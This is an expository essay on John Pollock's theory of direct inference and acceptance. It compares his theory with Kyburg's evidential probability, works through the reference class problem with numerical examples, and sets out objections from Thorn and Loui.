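# Objections to Pollock's theory of direct inference and acceptance

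## Pollock's theory and the problem it answers

Direct inference is reasoning from a statistic about a class of things to a probability about one member of that class. An insurer makes a direct inference when it uses the crash rate among young men in Maryland to give one of them a probability of crashing his car. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, mentions insurance pricing, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis as examples. Philosophers dispute which statistic to use when several apply, and whether a high enough figure ever entitles anyone simply to believe, for instance, that the young man will crash.

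John L. Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, developed one of the most detailed answers. He held that a known statistic gives a defeasible reason, one that further information can cancel, for assigning a probability to a single case, and often for an outright belief about it. *A theory of direct inference* (Pollock 1983) set out an early version. His 1990 book *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* gave the full system, and he kept revising it for the rest of his life. A late version (Pollock 2011) appeared in the journal *Synthese* after his death. Arguments by Henry Kyburg, on whose work Pollock built, by Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld, and by later Bayesians count against parts of this view.

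### One man, several death rates

Hans Reichenbach, who pioneered the modern theory, illustrated the difficulty with the example of a man of forty who has tuberculosis. In the passage, which *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints, Reichenbach wants the probability that the man will die. He could use the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis, and the man belongs to many other classes as well. Each rate may be sound, but they will usually differ, and arithmetic can't determine which one to use.

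In Thorn's everyday example, five percent of dogs have fleas, so one might put the probability that the neighbor's dog, Flint, has fleas at 0.05. But Flint is also a small-breed dog, a dachshund and a brown dog, and the flea rate may differ across those classes, in which case direct inference gives several different probabilities that Flint has fleas.

This is the reference class problem. The reference class is the class whose statistic a person applies to the case. Philosophers have mostly treated the problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who identify probabilities with frequencies in classes, and many have thought it fatal to their view. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability each face a version of it, because on all of them the probability of a proposition can change with how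 one classifies it. If he is right, adopting a different account of probability does not avoid the problem. More data does not obviously help with the one man in the bed either. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual.

Stating the problem exactly requires distinguishing two kinds of probability. A generic probability relates two properties. Pollock writes it prob(F/G), which can be read as "the probability of a G being an F". A singular probability concerns one case, and he writes it PROB(Fa), where a is the individual. *Probable Probabilities* gives the example of Herman, an adult male of Slavic descent. Medical statistics may supply the generic probability that such a man is lactose intolerant, but Herman's doctor, deciding how to treat him,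 wants the singular probability that Herman is lactose intolerant.

The two can come apart completely. In an example from Pollock (2007), in a fuller draft of *Probable Probabilities*, the generic probability that a car of a certain make has defective door locks is 0.09. A mechanic examines one such car and finds that its lock is defective. The singular probability for that car is now 1, and the generic probability is still 0.09. (In the 2007 draft, as in his older work, Pollock calls the two kinds "indefinite" and "definite".)

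A theory of direct inference has to connect the generic probabilities that statistical investigation yields with the singular probabilities people need for decisions. Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. In Pollock's notation, to find PROB(Fa), one looks for the narrowest property G such that one knows that a is G and knows prob(F/G), and sets PROB(Fa) equal to prob(F/G). For a particular dachshund, someone who knows the flea rates for dogs and for dachshunds should use the rate for dachshunds. Actuaries set insurance rates in roughly this way.

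Thorn breaks the rule into two principles. First, if the frequency of a property in a class is u and an individual belongs to that class, we have a defeasible reason to set the probability that the individual has the property at u. Second, a different frequency in a subclass that also contains the individual defeats the first inference. We can therefore draw a conclusion about Flint's fleas from what we know, without first surveying every class he belongs to, and give it up if a better statistic appears.

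As it stands, the rule has gaps. Suppose that sixty percent of small-breed dogs live to twelve, that forty percent of boarhounds do, and that there is no figure for dachshunds, which Thorn treats as both. Neither class contains the other, so the rule can't select the "narrowest". Reichenbach advised forming no judgment in such cases, but *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* disputes this advice. Another problem is that the narrowest class containing Flint contains only Flint. The frequency of flea-ridden dogs in that class is either 0 or 1, and an owner who knew which would not need statistics to tell whether Flint has fleas. The word "reliable" excludes this class from the rule but doesn't explain why the exclusion should be more than a convenience.

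### Belief, defeat and revision

A doctor who concludes that a patient is free of some disease with probability 0.93 can stop there, or she can go on to believe that the patient is free of it and use that belief as a premise. Philosophers call the second step acceptance. Much of what people believe about the world seems to rest on it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock points out that it is only highly probable that a dropped object will fall (a tornado might carry it off), yet he confidently expects his keys to fall when he drops them and thinks he is justified. The rule that permits this cannot simply be "believe whatever is probable". In Kyburg's lottery paradox, each ticket will very probably lose, so that rule would have us believe of every ticket that it will lose, though some ticket must win. Pollock says in *The Paradox of the Preface* that his acceptance rule is designed to handle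 this paradox. It does so through collective defeat, the principle that equally good reasons for jointly inconsistent conclusions all fail.

Pollock distinguished two ways in which an inference can be defeated. One is by a rebutting defeater, which counts directly against the conclusion. Suppose a naturalist sees many swans, all of them white, and infers that all swans are white. If she then sees a black swan in Australia, that swan is a rebutting defeater. She has to give up her conclusion but none of her earlier observations, since the swans she saw really were white. Her reasoning is defeasible because she can reject the conclusion and keep all the premises, whereas rejecting the conclusion of a deductive argument requires giving up a premise as well.

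Now suppose that she has never been to Australia and that an ornithologist, Herbert, tells her that some swans are not white. His testimony is a rebutting defeater too, although a fallible one. A reliable friend, Simon, then warns her that Herbert is incompetent. This gives her a reason to doubt that Herbert's statement is good evidence about swans, but no reason to think that all swans are white or to doubt that he made the statement. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater. Here it restores her original conclusion by defeating the argument against it. A person may construct all three arguments and entertain all three conclusions along the way. On Pollock's account, she ought to believe the conclusions that remain undefeated once every argument's effect on the others is taken into account. He built this procedure into OSCAR, a working computer architecture for a reasoning agent.

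Bayesians instead represent a person's state of mind by a probability for every proposition. Their basic rule for revising these probabilities is conditionalization, which says that when a person learns only Q, her new probability for P should equal her old probability for P given Q, which is PROB(P&Q) divided by PROB(Q). Suppose a homeowner gives probability 0.25 to finding the kitchen wall damp, and 0.2 to finding it damp and a pipe burst. Her probability for a burst pipe given a damp wall is 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. If she then finds the wall damp, 0.8 becomes her probability for a burst pipe. Every revision follows from the probabilities she had at the start. Pollock doubted that any real agent has such probabilities. According to an abstract collected in his *Publications* (2013), subjective probability "makes no sense as applied to realistic agents".

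### From a high probability to a belief

Pollock's generic probabilities are nomic, meaning that they concern laws of nature. Prob(F/G) is the proportion of physically possible Gs that are F, where a physically possible G is a pair of a world that obeys the actual laws and a thing that is G in that world. Because the proportion includes merely possible cases, a fair coin can have a probability of 0.5 of landing heads even if its owner tosses it once and then destroys it, although the frequency of heads in its actual tosses must then be 0 or 1.

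Pollock's theory of how people come to know such probabilities, and what they may infer from them, rests on a single rule, the statistical syllogism. If F is projectible with respect to G (a condition explained below) and r is greater than 0.5, then "c is G, and prob(F/G) is at least r" is a defeasible reason to believe that c is F. The reason gets stronger as r rises. Pollock gives the example of a newspaper report that the President is visiting Guatemala. A sensible reader believes the report because they think that reports of this kind in newspapers of this kind are mostly true.

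This is an acceptance rule, so its conclusion is that the President is visiting Guatemala, with no probability attached. The threshold is deliberately low, but a statistic of 0.51 gives only a weak reason for the conclusion.

Without the projectibility condition, the statistical syllogism would support contradictory conclusions. Thorn's dachshund, Flint, can be put in a class with every dachshund that dies before the age of twelve. Almost every member of this class dies before twelve, so the syllogism would give an excellent reason to think that Flint will too. But Flint can also be put in a class with the dachshunds that live past twelve, which would give an equally strong reason to think that he won't die before then. The same construction works against any inference of this form. It also undermines Reichenbach's rule, because both artificial classes are narrower than the class of dogs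 and would override it. Nelson Goodman had found a similar problem with induction in 1955, and called the properties that do support ordinary generalization "projectible". Pollock borrowed the term and confined the syllogism to such properties.

Pollock relied on projectibility without saying what makes a property projectible, and he admitted that no one had a good analysis of it. Thorn finds the same gap in the theories of direct inference since Reichenbach and offers his own criteria for which statistics are relevant. The gap is a real weakness, but Pollock may share it with anyone who thinks that people learn from experience, since induction also needs to distinguish projectible properties from non-projectible ones.

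Pollock accounts for narrower statistics through subproperty defeat. Suppose c is G and someone has concluded from prob(F/G) that c is F. If c is also H, H is projectible with respect to G, and prob(F/G&H) is lower than prob(F/G), that information undercuts the inference. Pollock believed the statistical syllogism needs no other principle of defeat.

It matters that the defeat is undercutting. In an invented example, 90 percent of a newspaper's reports are true, but only 60 percent of those that rely on a single unnamed source are. A reader who learns that the Guatemala report relies on such a source can no longer argue from the 90 percent figure, but she has not gained a reason to think the report false. She can apply the syllogism to the narrower class, where r is 0.6, and it still supports believing the report, though more weakly. If the narrower figure were 30 percent, the syllogism would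 give her no reason to believe the report, and provided that being false is also projectible, it would give her a reason of strength 0.7 to disbelieve it.

### What the probability calculus leaves open

All of this presupposes that somebody knows the statistic, and usually nobody does. There are figures for forty-year-olds and for people with tuberculosis, but none for forty-year-old tuberculosis patients with this man's job and diet. Pollock's main complaint is that the probability calculus, the mathematical rules that all probabilities obey, is far too weak to let us calculate the missing figures from the known ones.

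In his simplest example, proposition P has probability 0.7 and proposition Q has probability 0.6. The probability that both are true can be no higher than the smaller of the two, 0.6. It must be at least 0.3, because the two probabilities add up to 1.3 and the probability that at least one is true cannot exceed 1. The probability calculus cannot narrow this range any further, and it places the probability that at least one is true only between 0.7 and 1. A person who assumes that P and Q are statistically independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, gets a single value for the conjunction, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, but the calculus does not justify that assumption.

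Fixing the probability of every combination of n simple propositions generally requires a separate probability for each way of assigning truth and falsity to them, and there are 2ⁿ ways. For 300 propositions, that is about 10⁹⁰ probabilities, more than any brain stores. Pollock, who credits the observation to Gilbert Harman, compares this number with estimates of 10⁸⁰ to 10⁸⁵ elementary particles in the universe.

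People manage nonetheless, and the 2007 draft gives an example. Three hundred numbered blocks lie on a table. Each has a button that costs two dollars to push and makes a robot arm try to lift the block off the table. A successful lift earns a hundred dollars. Half of the blocks are greasy. The arm always lifts a dry block but lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. The player has 300 turns and may pay a dollar between turns to look at the table, though looking does not reveal which blocks are greasy. According to Pollock, most people quickly see that they should push each button once and never look. Most of the planning programs he surveyed could not represent the problem. The arm's success with block 17 might in principle depend on which of the other 299 blocks are still there, so a full description needs a separate probability for every possible arrangement. People assume that the other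 blocks make no difference.

Engineers and statisticians constantly assume independence, and often apologize for it. Another example in the draft returns to the door locks. The probability of a defective lock is 0.3 for cars that have power locks and come from a certain plant, and 0.01 for the rest. 33 percent of the cars come from that plant, and 85 percent have power locks. If the two properties are independent, 28 percent of the cars (0.33 × 0.85) have both, and the overall defect rate is about 0.09. Without that assumption, the share with both could be anywhere from 18 to 33 percent, and the defect rate anywhere from about 0.06 to about 0.11. That range may be tolerable for one calculation, but over a longer chain of calculations the ranges widen until they are useless.

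Pollock therefore wanted default values that it is reasonable to expect when there is no information to the contrary, and to abandon when such information turns up.

### The idle fact and the telling one

His central default has the forbidding name of nonclassical direct inference. If prob(A/B) = r, then for any further property C it is defeasibly reasonable to expect that prob(A/B&C) = r as well. Adding a condition leaves a generic probability where it was, unless there is some reason to think otherwise. ("Nonclassical" because the step goes from one generic probability to another. The classical kind ends in a singular probability.)

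Pollock's example is a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, whose probability of having an accident in a year is 0.07. If we also learned that his girlfriend is called Martha, everyone would still say 0.07, even though no insurer has figures for drivers who fit this fuller description and the probability calculus is consistent with any accident rate among them. Pollock claims that this answer is right and that traditional probability theory cannot explain why.

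Suppose that the driver has had two speeding convictions in the past year, and that among twenty-year-old male drivers in Maryland with such a record the accident probability is 0.15 (a figure invented for illustration). The broad class still supports an expectation of 0.07 for any narrower group within it, while the class with convictions supports 0.15 for any group within that class. The two expectations conflict for drivers with convictions and a girlfriend called Martha. Subproperty defeat resolves the conflict in favor of the more specific class, the one with convictions, so the expectation is 0.15. The girlfriend's name makes no difference to this figure, just as it made none to the earlier 0.07.

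One argument for the default is aimed at people who already assume independence. By the multiplication rule, the probability of a B being both A and C equals prob(C/B) times prob(A/B&C). If we replace the last factor with prob(A/B), as the default recommends, the result is prob(C/B) times prob(A/B), which makes A and C independent among Bs. The converse also holds if prob(C/B) is above zero. So assuming that accidents and girlfriends' names are independent among young Maryland drivers is equivalent to assuming that the name leaves the accident rate at 0.07. Pollock reports that many people find the first assumption natural but resist the second, which is inconsistent. This is an effective reply to a working statistician, but not to someone who would reject both assumptions.

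Pollock answers that person with a mathematical argument, which is the main advance of the late theory over the 1990 book, where he defended the default in a more complicated way. Of all the subsets of a set of ten million objects, 99 percent have within 0.08 percent of five million members. So "about five million" is nearly certain to be right as a guess at the size of an unspecified subset. Proportions cluster in the same way, so most ways of narrowing a class hardly change the rate. In an invented population of ten million drivers, 700,000 of whom have accidents, the accident rate is between 0.0697 and 0.0703 in more than 99 percent of all subsets.

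The clustering gets tighter as the population grows. Pollock assumes that any property the laws of nature permit has infinitely many physically possible instances, and that proportions among infinite sets obey the same algebra as proportions among finite ones. From these assumptions he proves that, given prob(A/B) = r, for any margin, however small, the probability is 1 that prob(A/B&C) lies within that margin of r. The statistical syllogism applies to this probability about probabilities as it does to any other, and so gives a defeasible reason to expect that prob(A/B&C) is r.

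A probability of 1 allows exceptions here. Plausibly, a real number has probability 1 of being irrational, yet infinitely many are rational. The speeding convictions are an exception of that kind, and one gives up the default on learning of them. Two steps in the argument are open to objection. Pollock assumes without argument that these second-order probabilities satisfy the projectibility condition. The count also gives equal weight to every subset of the drivers, though nearly all are arbitrary collections that correspond to no property anyone would mention.

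Both subproperty defeat and what Pollock calls overlap can override the default. In another of Pollock's examples, 15 percent of vertebrates are more than a year old and 80 percent are fish, so by default 12 percent are fish more than a year old. But fish are aquatic animals, and if 20 percent of aquatic animals are more than a year old, the better estimate is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent. Here subproperty defeat overrides an assumption of independence. To illustrate overlap, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a tenth of households own a red car, a fifth own a diesel car, and half own some car. Independence would imply that 2 percent of households own both a red car and a diesel car. But both properties entail owning a car, so all the households with either property are in the same half of the population. Among car owners the shares are 0.2 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.08, and half of that is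 4 percent of all households. The shared consequence doubles the estimate with no new statistic on households that own both. Pollock took cases like this to show that Reichenbach's two principles are sound but not a complete theory.

### The driver himself

The conclusions so far have been about kinds of driver. To reach one about a particular driver, Tom, Pollock needs an account of singular probability. He defines it using K, the conjunction of everything that the agent is warranted in believing. A belief is warranted if the agent would be justified in holding it after doing all the relevant reasoning. The singular probability of P, written PROB(P), is the proportion of the physically possible worlds where K is true in which P is also true.

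The definition makes singular probability partly physical and partly a matter of what the agent knows. The proportions depend on the laws of nature, and people discover them through statistical investigation. Pollock differs here from Rudolf Carnap, whose logical probabilities have the same form but take their proportions from logic alone. The set of worlds depends on K, so two agents who know different things about Tom can assign him different probabilities without either being mistaken. If K already includes the fact that Tom has had an accident this year, the probability that he has one is 1.

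Pollock can now derive classical direct inference in a few steps. He proves that PROB(Fa) equals prob(Fx/x = a & K). In Tom's case, the right-hand side is the generic probability of having an accident given that one *is Tom* and that everything in K holds. No survey could estimate this probability, because it concerns a single individual, but the agent can estimate it using the default that adding a condition leaves a generic probability unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. If K entails that Tom is a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, then being Tom while K holds is a narrower property than being such a driver. The agent should therefore expect the probability of an accident given the narrower property to be 0.07, the same as for such drivers in general. Since this probability equals the singular one, PROB(Tom has an accident) = 0.07.

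The rest works as it did for kinds of driver. The figure stays at 0.07 even though K also contains Martha's name and any number of other facts about Tom for which there are no statistics. When the agent learns of the convictions, K then entails that Tom belongs to the narrower class, and the invented figure for that class undercuts the old inference and supports 0.15.

The agent may also form an outright belief about Tom, and here the statistical syllogism behaves slightly differently from direct inference. An accident probability of 0.07 means a 0.93 probability of a clean year, so the statistical syllogism gives a strong defeasible reason to believe that Tom will have no accident, provided that the property is projectible. The convictions lower 0.93 to 0.85, which undercuts that reason and leaves a weaker one for the same belief. If the agent had instead learned that Tom had passed an advanced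 driving course whose graduates have an accident probability of, say, 0.03, the singular probability would have to change, because any differing statistic for a narrower class defeats a direct inference. The belief in a clean year would stand, because only a lower probability defeats the statistical syllogism, and the graduates' probability of a clean year is higher, at 0.97.

Pollock's definition guarantees agreement with conditionalization only if the agent keeps all her earlier warranted beliefs. He takes PROB(P/Q) to be the proportion of P-worlds among the worlds where both Q and K are true. If the agent learns Q and keeps every belief in K, the worlds that fit what she is now warranted in believing are exactly the worlds where Q and K are both true, so her new PROB(P) equals her old PROB(P/Q), as conditionalization requires. But most beliefs in K are themselves products of defeasible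 reasoning, and Q may defeat some of them. A naturalist whose K includes "all swans are white" must remove some belief from K before she can add that she has seen a black swan. Her new probability for P may then differ from her old conditional probability.

Pollock's treatment of the single case also avoids a problem with Reichenbach's advice to narrow the class. Followed to the end, that advice leads to a class with one member, where the frequency is 0 or 1 and the statistics are useless. Pollock accepts the narrowest description, which is this individual with everything the agent knows about him. Because a nomic probability covers possible worlds as well as the actual one, it can take any value even when it concerns a single individual, and the default supplies an estimate of that value from the broader classes for which people have data. Pollock thus replaces the question of which class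 Tom really belongs in with the question of which known statistic one should expect to carry over to him.

Subproperty defeat answers that question whenever one class lies inside the other. The man with tuberculosis is a harder case because neither men of forty nor people with tuberculosis are a subclass of the other. In the 1990 theory, the two inferences defeat each other, and the agent is left with no probability for the man's death. Pollock came to find this so limiting that he devised a rule for combining the two statistics.

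## Kyburg's evidential probability and conflicting reference classes

Henry Kyburg, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, had been publishing on conflicts of this kind since 1961. He held that the probability of a single case can be an interval instead of one number, and that the interval should be wider the less the known statistics settle. Pollock built his system by modifying Kyburg's. In an endorsement of the 1990 book, quoted in the bookseller Powell's listing, Kyburg wrote that no one had "even come close" to so thorough a treatment of uncertain reasoning. But the two disagree about cases like the man with tuberculosis.

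### Probability from accepted frequencies

Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, give a formal statement of Kyburg's theory of evidential probability. The theory holds that probabilities should be based on relative frequencies, as far as these are known, and that everything known about the particular case should bear on which frequency to use.

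Suppose a person accepts that between 30 and 40 percent of the balls in an urn are white, and all she knows about a certain ball is that it came from the urn. The evidential probability that the ball is white is then the interval [0.3, 0.4]. If she knows that exactly 35 of the 100 balls are white, the interval shrinks to the single value 0.35. If she knows nothing about the urn's contents, it is [0, 1]. On Kyburg's view, as Haenni and colleagues explain it, the endpoints of [0.3, 0.4] are bounds, and she has no grounds for picking 0.33 or any other value between them as her degree of belief.

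The theory also has a place for outright belief. A person accepts a statement as evidence when its frequency of error is below some small number, δ. From this evidence she works out probabilities, and she may accept any further claim whose probability has a lower end of at least 1 − ε, where ε is another small number. With ε at 0.05, a claim with probability [0.96, 0.99] qualifies and one with probability [0.90, 0.99] does not. Pollock's statistical syllogism, with its threshold of 0.5, is much more permissive. (Kyburg also denied that someone who accepts two claims must accept their conjunction.)

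In *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, which dates from the late 1980s, Kyburg (2013) requires that two statements have the same probability whenever a person knows that they are either both true or both false. Suppose someone has resolved to choose chocolate ice cream if and only if the next toss of a coin lands tails. Statistics about coins then fix the probability that he will choose chocolate, even if nobody has studied his taste in desserts. This requirement therefore supplies statistics for almost any statement, however unusual its subject. But these statistics often disagree, so Kyburg needs rules for discarding some of them.

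### An urn, a ball and five statistics

The formal version has three rules, richness, specificity and strength, which all depend on a definition of conflict. Two statistics conflict when neither interval contains the other, so 0.5 conflicts with 0.7, and [0.4, 0.8] conflicts with [0.3, 0.7]. But [0.3, 0.5] does not conflict with [0, 1], which contains it and is merely less precise.

This example, which extends one of Kyburg's, shows how the rules work. A room contains ten urns and 100 balls, 50 of them black. Nine of the urns hold four black balls and one white ball each. The tenth holds the other 55 balls, of which 14 are black. Someone picks an urn at random, then a ball at random from it. The ball turns out to be large and scratched, and we want the probability that it is black. The figures for large and scratched balls in the table are invented.

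| Reference class | Share that are black | What happens to the statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Balls in the room | 0.5 | Richness removes it |
| Draws of an urn and then a ball | about 0.745 | Specificity removes it |
| Such draws that yield a large ball | 0.60 to 0.70 | It survives |
| Such draws that yield a scratched ball | 0.65 to 0.80 | It survives |
| Such draws that yield a large, scratched ball | 0.20 to 0.95 | It survives but is too vague to affect the answer |

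The figure of 0.745 reflects how the person chose the ball. Nine times in ten she picks an urn in which four fifths of the balls are black, and one time in ten she picks the urn where the share is 14/55. The share of draws that yield a black ball is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55, or about 0.745. The figure of 0.5 ignores the choice of urn. Under richness, we drop a "marginal" statistic, one that leaves out part of the process, when it conflicts with a statistic for the whole process. Kyburg calls a similar rule the Bayesian principle, because a Bayesian would do the same calculation with 0.9 and 0.1 as prior probabilities.

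The specificity rule applies Reichenbach's preference for the narrower class only when classes conflict. Here it discards 0.745, the value for all the draws, because the draws that yield a large ball are a subset of these and their interval of 0.60 to 0.70 excludes it. Almost every theory of direct inference includes some version of this rule, though *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* observes that the rule's advocates have done little to argue for it.

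Strength applies to the statistics that are left. We consider every group of surviving intervals that is closed under conflict, meaning that it includes every survivor that conflicts with any of its members. Haenni and colleagues call such a group a difference set. The intervals for large balls and for scratched balls conflict because they overlap without either containing the other, so no difference set can include one and omit the other. The interval for large, scratched balls contains both of them and conflicts with neither. The difference sets are therefore the pair, the wide interval alone, and all three intervals together. For each set we find the shortest interval that covers its members. The pair gives [0.60, 0.80], and the other two sets give [0.20, 0.95]. The evidential probability is the shortest of these covers, [0.60, 0.80].

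Haenni and colleagues describe strength as controversial, and the example suggests why. The only statistic about balls that are both large and scratched allows anything from 0.20 to 0.95, yet the rule returns a much tighter interval based on two broader classes. The motive is sensible, since a person who knows almost nothing about a narrow class should not have to discard what she knows about a broad one. Most of the later argument is about whether the rule is the right way to act on that motive.

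Kyburg's paper adds the principle that a smaller sample is irrelevant once someone has observed a larger one that includes it. The principle rests on the kind of fact about subsets that Pollock later used to justify his defaults. Kyburg used such facts to reason from an observed sample to the population, whereas Pollock used them to reason from a known population to an unexamined subclass.

### Bernard's two tests

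Pollock's main case against Kyburg concerns a patient called Bernard. Sixty percent of people with his symptoms have a certain rare disease. The figure is 70 percent among those who also test positive on one diagnostic test, and 75 percent among those who test positive on another, apparently unrelated test. Bernard has tested positive on both, and there is no figure for people who test positive on both.

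Both classes with a positive test are narrower than the class of people with the symptoms, so their figures override the 60 percent. But neither class contains the other. As with the man with tuberculosis, the two inferences defeat each other in Pollock's 1990 theory, which leaves Bernard's doctor without a probability. This result is odder than Pollock acknowledges. Both test figures are higher than 60 percent, and only a lower one would defeat the statistical syllogism. If having the disease is projectible, the doctor still has an undefeated reason to believe that Bernard has it. Taken literally, the rules allow her to believe that he is ill while giving her no probability that he is.

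Pollock reports that Kyburg would put the probability in the interval from 0.7 to 0.75, and the formal rules do give that answer. Specificity removes 0.6. The values 0.7 and 0.75 conflict, so every difference set that contains one contains the other, and the shortest interval that covers both is [0.7, 0.75]. For patients who test positive twice, the doctor knows only that the share with the disease lies in [0, 1]. This interval conflicts with nothing and yields a longer cover, so strength passes over it. One curious feature is that the doctor's answer gets vaguer as she learns more. After only the first test, the probability was exactly 0.7. Haenni and colleagues accept that new evidence may widen an interval as well as narrow it. (In other cases Kyburg's rules breach conditionalization outright, which is the centre of Levi's and Seidenfeld's criticism.)

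Pollock finds the interval unsatisfactory because, if each positive test makes the disease more likely, two should make it more likely still, so the probability should lie above 0.75. Most doctors would probably agree, but they would be assuming that the two tests do not tend to make the same mistakes, which the three statistics do not establish. If the tests err independently, both among people who have the disease and among people who don't, Bayes's theorem gives a probability of about 0.82. Pollock's later rule for combining statistics gives the same value.

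Without that assumption, the probability could be far lower. Imagine 1,000 people with Bernard's symptoms, 600 of whom have the disease. Each test is positive for 200 people. Of those who test positive on the first, 140 have the disease, and of those who test positive on the second, 150 have it. Forty people test positive on both, but only 10 of them have the disease, perhaps because a common medicine triggers both tests in healthy patients. All three of the original statistics hold in this population, yet the disease rate among people who test positive on both tests is 25 percent.

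This suggests a different complaint from Pollock's. A doctor who assumes nothing about how the tests are related should answer [0, 1], and one who assumes that they are independent should answer about 0.82. The interval [0.7, 0.75] suits a doctor who thinks that the second test largely repeats the first, but Kyburg's rules produce it however the tests are related. A defender could reply that the interval summarizes the best available statistics, rather than estimating the disease rate among people who test positive twice, and that it will be replaced once someone counts those patients. This reply answers the charge of error but does not help the doctor much, since she has seen two positive results and has to decide on a treatment now.

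Kyburg also may not have held the view that Pollock criticizes. Pollock cites Kyburg's 1974 book, *The Logical Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Kyburg (1983) conceded that readers of that system had trouble telling when they had found the right reference class, and offered a better organized framework for choosing one. The 1980s versions of his theory do not lead to [0.7, 0.75]. In *Computing Reference Classes*, a 1986 workshop paper on programming Kyburg's rules, Loui (2013) says that Kyburg does not merge conflicting intervals, and that one must instead find the strongest statistic that "dominates" every statistic it conflicts with, most commonly because it is about a narrower class.

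In Loui's example, the New York Mets win between 40 and 80 percent of their home games, and between 30 and 70 percent of the games in which Keith Hernandez bats. These intervals conflict and neither class is narrower, so we can't use either interval for a home game in which Hernandez bats and have to look for another class. By the same reasoning, 0.7 and 0.75 conflict in Bernard's case, and we can't use either. The class of people who test positive twice conflicts with nothing, but it supports only the interval [0, 1].

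Kyburg's own paper supports the same conclusion. He considers a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican, where 90 percent of Quakers and 20 percent of Republicans are pacifists. He argues that neither figure is the relevant one, and that the share of pacifists among Republican Quakers could be anything. Kyburg thinks it "not entirely unreasonable" to end in ignorance here, and although one can sometimes do better, he doubts that any general procedure for doing so is credible. The later rules, by contrast, would always return an interval, in this case [0.2, 0.9].

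Loui describes one way to do better within Kyburg's system. Applied to Bernard, the method starts with every pair of one person who tested positive on the first test and one who tested positive on the second. Both members have the disease in 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 of the pairs, and neither does in 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 of them. The method then discards the mixed pairs, in which only one person is ill. The pair of Bernard with himself remains, because he cannot be both ill and well. Both members have the disease in 0.525/0.6 = 0.875 of the remaining pairs, which is higher than both of the original figures, as Pollock wanted.

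However, the method is not sound as it stands, because it ignores the 60 percent rate among people with the symptoms. Suppose both tests were worthless, so that 60 percent of those who tested positive on either one had the disease. The answer should stay at 0.6, but the same calculation gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Loui warns that other known statistics can interfere with a class of this kind, and the rate among people with the symptoms looks like an example.

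Pollock's attribution fits the version of the theory that Kyburg and Choh Man Teng published in 2001, which Haenni and colleagues draw on, but not Kyburg's rules of the 1980s. Under the earlier rules, Bernard's doctor either ends up with no information or finds a further reference class and gets a probability higher than either test gives. Pollock's objection applies to neither result.

### A vague figure for a narrow class

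Kyburg's statistics concern things that exist, whereas Pollock's nomic probabilities also cover merely possible cases. In Kyburg's formal version, a statement about the share of Ts among Rs is true if the share among actual Rs falls within the stated interval. This disagreement about what statistics are has little effect on the rules for choosing among them. Kyburg allows that one may read the statistics in his paper as chances, as frequencies in an arbitrarily long run, or as frequencies summed over possible worlds.

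Kyburg's use of intervals matters most for one-member classes, such as the class that contains only Flint the dachshund, where the frequency of fleas is 0 or 1. Kyburg assigns such a class the interval [0, 1], which conflicts with no other interval, so Flint's owner can still use the 5 percent rate for dogs. Kyburg can thus explain why Reichenbach was right to exclude such classes, whereas Pollock keeps them and relies on his default.

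The same treatment extends to larger classes for which the information is poor. In an example from Thorn, 25 percent of Californians have a university degree, but someone knows only that between 10 and 40 percent of southern Californians do. On Kyburg's theory, she may still use 0.25 as the probability that a particular southern Californian has a degree, because the vaguer interval contains it. Pollock would agree, since on his account a narrower class defeats an inference only if it supports a conclusion that contradicts the original one.

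An awkward consequence of Kyburg's test is that learning slightly more can turn a precise probability into something close to ignorance. If the range for southern Californians were 25 to 99 percent, it would still contain 0.25, so the answer would be exactly 0.25. If she then learned enough to raise the lower limit to 26 percent, the intervals would conflict, the narrower class would take precedence, and the answer would become [0.26, 0.99].

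Thorn's main objection concerns cases just inside that boundary. Suppose that 51 percent of the balls in urns made by the ACME company are red, and that ball b is in an ACME urn holding exactly 100 balls. Given only this information, the probability that b is red is 0.51. Someone then inspects the urn under lighting that reveals only whether each ball is white, and she counts 49 white balls, so at most 51 can be red. The interval for this urn is [0, 0.51], which contains 0.51, so Kyburg's rule leaves the original probability unchanged. According to Thorn, Pollock's theory does the same, as does a related theory by the computer scientist Fahiem Bacchus.

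That can't be right. A probability of 0.51 would be appropriate only if she were sure that all 51 other balls were red. If any of them might be blue, the expected number of red balls is below 51, so the probability for b should be below 0.51. She has learned something unfavorable about this urn from the inspection, and all three theories require her to ignore it.

Thorn keeps Kyburg's idea that a narrower class defeats an inference only when a person knows too much about it, but he changes the test for "too much". His test compares b's urn with an anonymous set of 100 balls about which the person knows only that they all come from ACME urns. If she can say anything about the share of red balls in the urn that she could not say about the set, she may not apply the general figure to the urn. She can rule out more than 51 red balls in the urn, but not in the set, so the inference to 0.51 fails.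 The class containing only Flint passes the test because his owner knows no more about it than about any other set of one dog, so the 5 percent rate still applies to him.

A similar check applies to the members of the broad class that fall outside the narrow one. Thorn adapts an example from Pollock in which at least 90 percent of birds can fly and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least 9/11 of birds and sea tortoises taken together can fly. Herman is a sea tortoise, and someone who knew nothing about whether sea tortoises fly would have to conclude that he very probably can. Kyburg and Pollock both block this inference by denying that "bird or sea tortoise" is projectible, which Thorn considers ad hoc because neither offers criteria for projectibility.

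Thorn's own explanation is that the person knows too much about the creatures in the class that are not sea tortoises. They are all birds, so at least 90 percent of them fly. If she had instead removed an anonymous group of the same size, she could guarantee only that 80 percent of the remainder fly. (Thorn prints 8/11 where the arithmetic gives 8/10, but his argument needs only a figure below 90 percent.) Herman is therefore a distinguishable member of the class, and she may not treat him as randomly drawn from it.

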